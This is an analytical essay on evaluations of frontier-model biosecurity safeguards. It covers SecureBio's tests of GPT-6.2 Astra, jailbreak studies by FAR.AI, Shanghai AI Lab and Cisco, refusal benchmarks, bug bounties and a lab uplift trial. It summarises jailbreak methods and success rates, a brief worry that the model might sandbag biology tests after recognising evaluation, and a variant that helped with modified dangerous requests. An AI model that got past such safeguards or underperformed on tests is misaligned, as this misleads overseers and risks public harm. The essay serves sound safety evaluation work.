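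FAR.AI found no complete break in 40 hours, while the institute, which had inside information and made repeated attempts, found seven. The two did not test identical systems, but the contrast still suggests that if OpenAI had hired only FAR.AI, it could have launched with a much more reassuring report and, quite possibly, several universal jailbreaks still working.

ChatGPT agent seemed to change while SecureBio was testing it. It stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. Such a change could easily make a model look less capable than the version customers later receive.

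### Three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

By autumn 2026, OpenAI's flagship was GPT-6 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, which is a problem of alignment rather than biology. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. SecureBio gives the dates of its assessment:

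- On 26 October, SecureBio received access.
- On 30 October, it gave OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- On 6 November, it received updated configurations that were candidates for launch.
- On 13 November, it delivered its final report.
- On 17 November, OpenAI released the model.

The "railfree" variant, which had no biological safeguards, showed most clearly what the model could do. The variants with only their classifiers turned off showed how the trained refusals performed on their own, and the production variants had all the safeguards that customers encounter.

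SecureBio found no large change in capability. The first variant with its classifiers off scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert baseline of 21.6%. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on questions about human pathogens, but worse on general molecular biology and very specialised biology. In another test, the railfree variant tried to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. Its results ranged from 77.9% to 106.6% of the published performance.

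OpenAI rated the model High in biology. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate sets of tests for High and Critical. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports slightly worse performance on the High tests and slightly better performance overall on the Critical tests. He doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't certain.

Some newer tests come closer to measuring the abilities in the Critical definition. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one by an outside firm, Sequitur Research, that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms as stand-ins. In another, the model predicts the results of 21 experiments that seven academics have not yet shared publicly. OpenAI treats both as exploratory, so neither is a pass-or-fail test for release.

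One of SecureBio's benchmarks measures whether an AI agent will help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, and how well it does so. Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. A model this capable should refuse the task, but the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant with its classifiers off almost never did. Earlier pre-release models had refused every time, even with their classifiers off.

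| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Trained refusals | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | No | Off | 0% |
| First variant without classifiers | Yes | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant without classifiers | Yes | Off | 100% |
| Three production configurations | Yes | On | 100% |

The first variant sometimes replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and then helped with the rest. SecureBio thought this could reduce the direct risk, but a user might still apply the help to something harmful. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the benchmark.

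The production variants had refused throughout because their classifiers blocked the requests. Customers would have noticed nothing wrong, and a tester with access only to the finished product would have recorded a 100% refusal rate both before and after the repair. But a model that refuses only 2% of these requests on its own depends almost entirely on its classifiers, so anyone who got past them would meet very few refusals.

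Weaker classifiers, or none, may also apply to some users. SecureBio notes that a developer might switch them off for trusted access, and OpenAI already supplies approved organisations with GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses fewer biology questions. The model's own refusals would matter more for these users, especially if an approved organisation had a dishonest employee.

According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi, the company adjusted the refusals of GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller related model, Sol, "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". That sentence covers high-risk requests in general, so it may not refer to SecureBio's finding. Thezvi praises OpenAI for reporting the regressions plainly but considers them only partly mitigated.

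### A repair step more than a gate

OpenAI used evidence from SecureBio's assessment to repair the model, but OpenAI's leadership made the release decision. Nothing in SecureBio's account suggests that, if the results were bad, SecureBio could have delayed the release until it was satisfied.

The repair was still valuable, and SecureBio was able to check it before release. OpenAI made the change even though the production variants were already refusing every request, which suggests that it wanted the layers to work separately as well as together.

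We do not know what OpenAI would have done if the repair had failed. The release came more than two weeks after the preliminary findings but only four days after the final report. Four days is enough time to read a report and call off a launch, but probably not to retrain a model and have outsiders test it again. A serious problem that first appeared in the final report would have been a better test of whether the assessment could delay a release.

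SecureBio, too, is only partly independent of OpenAI. It chose its own methods for testing GPT-6.2 Astra, with suggestions from OpenAI on how to get the best performance from the model. But in 2025 its experts had helped OpenAI refine its description of likely attackers, on which the company based its safeguards. That work gives SecureBio useful knowledge of the system, but also makes both organisations more likely to overlook the same threat.

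### What a few weeks of access can establish

SecureBio had only a week, from 2 to 9 April 2026, to test two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, both with the biological filters off. The later version scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, better than every expert who had taken it. Three specialists also spent about 22 hours questioning the models by hand and found the refusals fairly robust, though not in every case. SecureBio did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks and said it was uncertain whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

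Because the filters were off all week, SecureBio could not judge how often the finished product would refuse. The GPT-6.2 Astra assessment addressed this by comparing the same model with and without its classifiers. The extra time also allowed a second round, in which SecureBio could test the fix for the fault it had reported.

The GPT-5.5 results also show that counting refusal statements can make a model seem safer than it is. On an earlier test involving DNA-order checks, the later version wholly or partly refused 23% of the tasks, but it typically submitted a partly correct answer even when it refused. In other tests, it wrote that it would not help and then did some of the work.

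In three weeks, testers can compare a model with its predecessors on existing tests, notice a large change such as a fall in refusals from 100% to 2.1%, and check a simple repair. But SecureBio measured the repair on the same benchmark that had exposed the problem, so the result is weaker evidence about dangerous requests that differ from those in the benchmark. Refusal rates can vary widely between kinds of request. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this earlier model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts in a broader set, whereas the best models refuse over 90%.

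A model that refuses 100 out of 100 independent requests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who can keep trying may need only a few failures. SecureBio lists four kinds of test for GPT-6.2 Astra, covering knowledge, work by AI agents, refusals and questioning by virologists. None is a sustained search for jailbreaks like the one the AI Security Institute carried out in 2025.

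Small differences in ability are hard to interpret too. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that on 30 October OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's scores for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original run had used web search, but the comparison models had not. The correction is nearly as large as the three-point gain SecureBio later reported for GPT-6.2 Astra on virology, although the two figures come from different tests.

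GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and thezvi worries that it might deliberately do worse on biological tests. There is no direct evidence that it did, but if a model can hide some of its ability, a low score is less reassuring, even if testers have more time.

### The biology bug bounty

OpenAI also pays outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in models it has already released. It began with ChatGPT agent, offering $25,000 for the first prompt that obtained answers to all ten questions in a biological and chemical challenge, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI has since changed the terms in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and a later announcement.

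| Model | Questions | Top reward | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | Opened in 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | Applications from 25 August to 15 September 2025; testing from 16 September |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | Applications from 23 April to 22 June 2026; testing until 27 July |
| GPT-5.6 onwards | A challenge set by OpenAI | $50,000 | Ongoing from July 2026 |

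Reducing the challenge from ten questions to five lets a jailbreak qualify with fewer successful answers, so OpenAI could learn about weaknesses that the earlier rules would have missed. But the GPT-5.5 programme covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The early programmes also promised the full reward only to the first person to find a universal jailbreak. Anyone who found a second could receive only a smaller, discretionary award, even though OpenAI would need to fix that weakness too.

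On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement includes no results from earlier rounds, such as how many people took part, how long they spent or whether anyone won. OpenAI might have doubled the reward because nobody had won and it wanted to attract more skilled people, or because someone had won and it wanted to find further weaknesses.

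OpenAI has good reason for secrecy here, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But it could publish totals without describing any method, as Anthropic did for its public challenge in February 2025. The bounty can help OpenAI repair its models, but without such totals outsiders learn almost nothing from it about how hard the models are to jailbreak.

### What users asked after release

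On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into what ordinary users had been asking ChatGPT. The main finding, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), was that hundreds of people had asked about making biological weapons and poisons after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in summer 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Digital Trends reports that biology and terrorism experts later judged some of the information dangerously accurate. The Journal also described a test in which Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of several chatbots.

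The investigation does not show that any of these users could have made a weapon, because an attacker needs more than an accurate answer. Still, some users apparently got dangerous answers in everyday use, after skilled red-teamers had spent weeks looking for complex attacks.

OpenAI banned the accounts involved but did not notify the police or other authorities, and American law did not require it to. In its 2025 system card, however, OpenAI had said it might report users to law enforcement in extreme cases, and gave this as one reason for considering the remaining risk acceptable. If none of these cases was extreme enough, the possibility of a report is unlikely to deter many people.

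OpenAI's main defence is that stricter safeguards would turn away people who need the models. According to the Journal, its executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on them. Digital Trends adds that OpenAI now combines model training and account enforcement with further checks on sensitive biological questions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra "the best model in the world for scientists", so refusing too often would also harm one of its selling points.

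The Journal also reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, even though employees kept finding problematic answers after the model's release. It is unclear what the lower rating changed in practice. OpenAI had publicly treated GPT-5 as High in biology at launch, and it gave the later GPT-5.6 family the same rating.

Whether OpenAI should have gone to the police is harder to judge than whether the model should have answered. Unlike an account ban, a police report could lead to an investigation. But some of those asking may have been students, novelists or amateur testers. Reporting all of them would expose innocent people to investigation and might discourage scientists from asking legitimate questions, so a company needs a way to identify the few who seem to be making real preparations.

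## Independent tests of 2026: why their figures disagree

In July 2026, two research organisations each published tests of several companies' models. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave dangerous answers on 60% of one set of biology tasks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a ranking by FAR.AI, reports no universal jailbreak for the same model. Both results can be true, despite seeming to contradict each other, because the Shanghai researchers counted the tasks that drew dangerous answers, while FAR.AI counted universal jailbreaks.

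### Counting tasks and counting jailbreaks

The Shanghai researchers trained an AI model to write jailbreaks and used it against 14 other models. The attacker had up to 18 attempts at each dangerous task and could change its approach after a refusal. If an AI judge rated any answer dangerous, the task counted as a failure for the model under attack.

The scores depended heavily on the choice of tasks. The researchers drew 100 specialised tasks from the SafeSci-Bio collection. Attacks succeeded on 60% of these against GPT-5.5, on 26% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and on all of them against three other models. On another 200 tasks from SoSBench-Bio, which has broader requests, attacks succeeded on every task against ten of the 14 models, and on 59.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, one of the two most resistant models.

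FAR.AI instead began with the jailbreaks, assembling 1,500 mostly from publicly known techniques. It combined the techniques at random for 1,000, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. Each jailbreak stayed the same throughout the test. FAR.AI tried them in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. It called a jailbreak universal if the jailbreak obtained dangerous answers to at least 75% of the 72 questions in any one field.

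| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which FAR.AI also tested, had no universal jailbreaks either.

A model can do badly on one measure and well on the other. Suppose that each of 100 dangerous questions can be unlocked by a wording that works for that question and no other. An attacker with enough attempts would get all 100 answers, so the model would score 100% by the Shanghai method. FAR.AI would find no universal jailbreak, because no wording works on more than one question.

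A universal jailbreak is probably more useful to a novice than attacking each question separately, because a novice can copy it from someone else and reuse it. Separate attacks take more work and leave more traces. The 100 SafeSci-Bio tasks could take up to 1,800 attempts, which would give a company that monitors accounts many chances to notice. Neither study tested that monitoring, so both leave out one of the main defences against a persistent attacker.

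### How 18 attempts raise the score

Allowing 18 attempts can make a small weakness look large. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 5% chance per attempt and 18 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%. A model that blocked 95% of attempts could therefore get the same score as GPT-5.5.

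| Chance of success per attempt | After 5 attempts | After 18 attempts | After 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 30% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 60% | 92% |
| 25% | 76% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

On the same assumptions, Claude Opus 4.8's 26% corresponds to about 1.7% per attempt. The 100% scores are hard to interpret because, as the last row shows, attackers would still succeed on about 199 of 200 tasks against a model that blocked three attempts in four. The ten models that scored 100% on SoSBench-Bio may therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to attack.

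Real attempts are not independent, however. The Shanghai attacker learned from each refusal, which should make its later attempts more likely to succeed. Tasks also differ in difficulty. A model might comply with 60 of 100 tasks at the first attempt and refuse the other 40 however often the attacker tried. Its score would also be 60%, but another 18 attempts would not change it, whereas they would raise it to 84% if attempts were independent. Publishing the share of tasks on which the attacker had succeeded after each attempt would help to distinguish these cases.

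The score also depends on the attacker. The Shanghai researchers gave their attacker model special training. With the same 18 attempts, it succeeded on 32% of tasks against GPT-5.5 before that training and 60% afterwards. The training seems to have mattered much less against Claude Opus 4.8, where the trained attacker succeeded on 26% of tasks and the best comparison model on 25%. With only 100 tasks, a one-point difference could easily be chance.

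### How well the Shanghai claims hold up

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labeled the answers as dangerous or harmless, and the Shanghai researchers do not report checking its labels against human ones. Labeling errors matter more than usual in this study because a single "dangerous" label loses a task. If GPT-4o mislabeled 1% of harmless answers as dangerous, and its errors were independent, about 17% of tasks would count as lost over 18 attempts even if the tested model never gave a dangerous answer.

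The judge was probably more accurate than that on clear refusals, since one of the weaker attackers succeeded on only 12% of tasks against Claude Opus 4.8. But vague or partly wrong answers are harder to judge than refusals, and models that refuse less often will give more of them.

The researchers also trained their attacker on data from SafeSci-Bio, the collection that supplied the 100 specialised test tasks. It is unclear whether they kept the test tasks out of the training data. Such an overlap couldn't explain the results on SoSBench-Bio, where most models did even worse.

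A more serious gap is that the researchers did not check whether a search engine, a textbook or an older model would have given the same information. Their rates are therefore weak evidence of marginal risk, since a fact that GPT-4o labels dangerous might be in any university library.

The study's boldest claim has the least support. According to the abstract, laboratory work showed that some of the biological designs the models produced "can be physically realized under controlled experimental settings". But later in the paper the researchers say they did not synthesise the hazardous proteins, for biosafety reasons, and the section headed as laboratory results contains computer predictions. They argue that synthesis is routine, so the designs are a practical danger. They were right not to make the proteins, but the abstract describes an experiment they say they did not carry out.

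The jailbreak rates are still useful evidence that a persistent automated attacker can get worrying answers from most models, and that some models resist much better than others. The claim about physical results should not influence a release decision.

### FAR.AI's results for biology

FAR.AI's headline figures can mislead in a different way. They include 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of these worked in biology. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models in the ranking.

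Grok improved in biology. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, so neither "safer" nor "less safe" describes the change in all five fields.

Biology probably did better because the companies screen it more strictly. Timm and colleagues also asked their questions without a jailbreak and recorded how often the company's system blocked a request before the model began to answer. Each of the four models' systems blocked at least 80% of the biology requests. Gemini's blocked almost all of them, but none of the requests about nuclear material, explosives or cyberattacks.

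The zeros in the biology result are less certain than they look. Like the Shanghai researchers, FAR.AI used AI judges, but its staff also labelled 600 answers by hand to measure the judges' errors. The judges marked 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. In biology, they missed 20 of the 60 successful attacks.

If those misses were evenly spread, a jailbreak that worked on every biology question would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. They can't be spread that evenly, since ten jailbreaks reached 75% for Grok 4.3, but others may well have fallen short because of the judges. FAR.AI accepts that its tests may have missed some jailbreaks and says this doesn't affect the comparison between models. That is more reassuring in chemistry, where the models differ widely, than in biology, where all four got zero in the random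 search.

The prices also depend on assumptions. The $58 and $278 are averages across all five fields for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that $24 was enough in Grok's weakest field. But Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost for Grok starts at $102 for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure it is reliable.

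For biology, FAR.AI estimates with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak by random search, if one exists, would cost at least about $14,200 for each model. When 1,000 random combinations all fail, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%. But there are more than 100 million possible combinations, so 0.3% could still be 300,000 working jailbreaks. An organised group could also afford $14,200.

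### A minimum standard without adaptive attacks

FAR.AI used its tests to define a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must not reliably give usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty when someone uses a common or easy-to-find jailbreak. The first version covers 67 techniques and combinations of them.

A standard like this avoids the difficult question of how safe a model has to be. Failing it shows that a developer has not matched defences that competitors already use and have described publicly, but Timm and colleagues say that passing does not make a model secure. They recommend screening the user's request, the model's reasoning and its answer separately.

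The standard excludes adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to search for a jailbreak that works. FAR.AI left them out because they were too expensive to run at this scale, but it acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore got their perfect scores without facing the attacks most likely to succeed. The Shanghai attacker was adaptive, which is probably an important reason GPT-5.5 did so much worse in that study. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute also used repeated rounds of attack to find seven universal jailbreaks for early versions of ChatGPT agent.

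A fail is therefore more informative than a pass. If a model fails in a field where it could give serious help, its developer has good reason to delay the release and add defences that other companies already have. A pass means only that the developer should go on to harder tests.

FAR.AI tested ChatGPT agent before OpenAI released it, so it is not a complete outsider. It has published enough of its method for others to check most of its reasoning, but it shares the details of successful jailbreaks only with governments, developers and established researchers.

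### Cisco's five-turn test

A third set of figures caused confusion the same month. The Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, had bypassed the biological safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to Digital Trends, they needed no more than five conversational turns to get potentially dangerous answers. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that someone who keeps trying long enough could get past any model's safeguards.

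The Next Web reported this under a headline about bioweapon queries and attack success rates of up to 88%. The 88% matches a figure in an earlier Cisco report, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 models on many kinds of harmful content, including hate speech and profanity. Success rates for multi-turn attacks ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. The researchers tested the models without the content filters that a finished product may have, so these rates are not evidence about the classifiers that companies use to block biology content.

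The report shows how much a success rate depends on the way testers conduct the conversation. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with a single message and 24.68% of the time when the attacker could adapt over several turns. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the rate was about 35 points lower over several turns than with a single message. Model settings also affect the rate. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut its rate over several turns from 88.30% to 43.47%.

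Cisco counted individual attacks, with about five in an average conversation, whereas the Shanghai researchers counted a series of up to 18 attempts as one success or failure. We therefore can't tell which model is safer by comparing Cisco's 25% for GPT-5.4 with the Shanghai study's 60% for GPT-5.5.

### Asking without a jailbreak

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures how chatbots respond when people ask about biological weapons directly, as many will. Over three rounds of review, 15 specialists agreed on each of its 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026). A model should refuse 398 of them from ordinary users, 249 on the most dangerous topics and 149 on risky research. The other 144 are harmless, though some are close to the boundary.

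The researchers gave each of 52 models every prompt ten times. If a company's filter had not blocked the request, three AI judges voted on whether the answer contained what the user had asked for. The judges did not assess whether the answer was correct.

The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the 398 dangerous prompts, with open-weight models all in the lower half of the range. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. On one dangerous topic, which the researchers do not name, most of the models answered every prompt.

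Three of the tests included both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

| What the testers counted | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeSci-Bio tasks lost within 18 attempts (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 60% | 26% |
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,500, in five fields (FAR.AI) | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous prompts answered without a jailbreak, May 2026 (BioTIER) | 33% | 5% |
| The same prompts, July 2026 (BioTIER) | 48% | 5% |

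GPT-5.5 answered a third or more of BioTIER's dangerous prompts without a jailbreak, yet it resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's jailbreaks. One reason is that the two tests used different kinds of questions. BioTIER includes research topics that some scientists have good reason to ask about, and that a developer might deliberately allow, while FAR.AI chose questions with little or no legitimate use. FAR.AI also counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on most of the questions, so a model could answer quite a few of them and still have no universal jailbreak.

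### Refusals that change after launch

Test results also disagree because companies change their safeguards after release, as the last two rows of the table show. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July, a few weeks after the original runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's had stayed the same. The rate at which each model answered harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points.

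In May, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself. By July, almost all came from a filter that blocked the request before the model could answer, which suggests that Google had added the filter or made it stricter. FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of 29 June, around the time of SecureBio's second run. If FAR.AI had tested it in May, it might have found universal biology jailbreaks that the filter later blocked.

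SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Between 29 October and 5 November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, and it still refused about 99% of the dangerous ones. This fits Anthropic's statements that it has been reducing wrongful blocks. Grok 4.7's refusal rate for dangerous prompts fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%.

These changes weaken any release decision that relies on a single round of tests. A developer may launch a model because its safeguards did well in testing, then loosen them a month later without a new release to prompt another review. Regular testing by outsiders can detect this, and a developer could also commit to repeating its own safeguard tests whenever it changes a filter.

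### Whether the weakest model sets the level of safety

FAR.AI subtitled its launch post "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". The reasoning is that someone refused by Claude can try Gemini, then Grok, and so on until a model helps. Strict safeguards at one company then inconvenience its honest users without stopping a determined attacker.

BioTIER gives this argument some support. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. An attacker who wants an answer of some kind gains little by trying several models. Even the four leading closed models that SecureBio retested in July answered about 60% of the prompts between them, and Claude Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total.

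BioTIER does not check whether a model's answers are correct, and an attacker needs correct answers. A permissive model that makes serious mistakes may be less useful to an attacker than a strict one that occasionally complies. The level of safety therefore depends on the least safeguarded model that is capable enough to help. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability. If that is right, strict safeguards on the best closed models delay attackers' access to each new level of capability by a few months, which may be worth having but is not lasting protection.

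The argument can also support opposite policies. FAR.AI uses it to call for a common minimum that every developer should meet, but a developer that looks only at marginal risk could use it to justify weaker safeguards. If every company did so, each could cite the others' safeguards as a reason not to improve its own. That seems to me a good reason to prefer a common minimum, even a low one.

### Hours of expert work

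Percentages become less useful when nearly every model fails. The UK's AI Security Institute also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reports that this time rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months for some models. His team still broke every system it tested, so a success rate would have stayed at 100% and missed the roughly 40-fold improvement.

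The time it takes to break safeguards is a fairly good measure of whether they are keeping pace with attackers. The institute's experts get better with practice, so if they still need longer, the defences have probably improved faster than they have. Davies also finds that a model's general capability explains only about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models, so developers can't expect safeguards to improve by themselves as models become more intelligent. Davies credits engineering work for the gains, and Timm and colleagues also attribute the strong results of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of building and testing layered defences.

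Seven hours is only a working day for an expert. A novice might take much longer, or only minutes if the expert has posted the jailbreak online. The measure also works only when a person carries out the attack. Automated attackers like the one from Shanghai replace expert hours with computing costs, so testers will increasingly need to report both. Davies's examples include ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which are older than most of the models in the July studies, so the current figure could be quite different.

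### What the developers say

Both July teams say they contacted developers before publishing, but neither published any replies. The closest responses are comments Anthropic and OpenAI gave The New York Times about other transcripts in which chatbots gave scientists dangerous biological guidance. According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, said plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act. OpenAI said one example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

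The same objection applies to the July studies, since neither tested whether the answers were correct or would help anyone. FAR.AI responds that jailbreaks no longer greatly reduce the quality of answers from the most capable models. It cites recent research, although Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4 had found large losses of accuracy.

Outsiders have limited means of settling the disagreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe inconsistent channels for reporting jailbreaks and non-disclosure agreements that keep findings from the public. Researchers may also break a company's rules just by asking a model for harmful material. Gleave heads FAR.AI and has an interest in easier publication, but the problem he describes limits what anyone can learn from these tests, because the people with the best access to a model are often the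 least free to publish what they find. The developers' objection concerns what people can do with a model's answers, so addressing it would take an uplift trial rather than more jailbreak tests.

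## Laboratory trials: how much AI help improves a novice's results

A jailbreak rate measures how often an attacker can get dangerous-looking answers from a model. It does not measure what anyone could do with those answers, so the Shanghai team's 60% for GPT-5.5 is not an estimate of risk. A model that always complied would help nobody if its answers were wrong. Even a 5% compliance rate could be dangerous if the model supplied the one thing a capable attacker lacked.

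Uplift trials come closer to measuring risk. Researchers published two large ones in February 2026, both using AI models from mid-2025. In one, novices working in a real laboratory got little measurable benefit from AI, while in the other, AI made novices more than three times as accurate at solving biology problems on a computer.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest public trial of its kind. The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

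The organisers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the ordinary internet, including textbooks and YouTube, but no AI. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. These included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had been unable to clear. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

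The tasks were harmless stand-ins. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a sample of RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

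The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were the cells, the DNA and the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Kept cells alive to the required standard | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by one person on the main outcome. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

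Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant when Hong and colleagues counted all the participants. People with AI also succeeded at the cell task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues then divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of participants who reached the step was larger in the AI group.

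### What "1.4 times" means

So few people finished that Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

If 20 out of 100 novices would complete a task using only the internet, the best estimate is that 28 would complete it with AI, with an interval of 15 to 52. AI could therefore have made novices somewhat worse, made no difference, or more than doubled their success rate. Under the statistical model, the probability that AI helped at least a little was 85.5%. A fivefold effect looks very unlikely, at least for these AI models and tasks. Hong and colleagues had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

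The top of the interval is just below Anthropic's 2.8-fold limit for Opus 4, but that limit applied to scores on a written plan, not to the chance of completing a laboratory task.

The trial was too small because nearly everyone had expected novices to do better. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means much more than a tripling, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

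The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and sat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design.

### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

A lack of tacit knowledge among the participants now looks like an incomplete explanation for the small effect, though it fits with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks.

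The researchers looked closely at the DNA task, the only one in which the AI group did not have the higher success rate. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method. They could do this entirely at a computer, so it should have suited the AI models.

According to the trial's original records, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 people completed the task, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had asked for several items and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted, using what people had written in their notebooks about their final attempts:

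| Stage reached in the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
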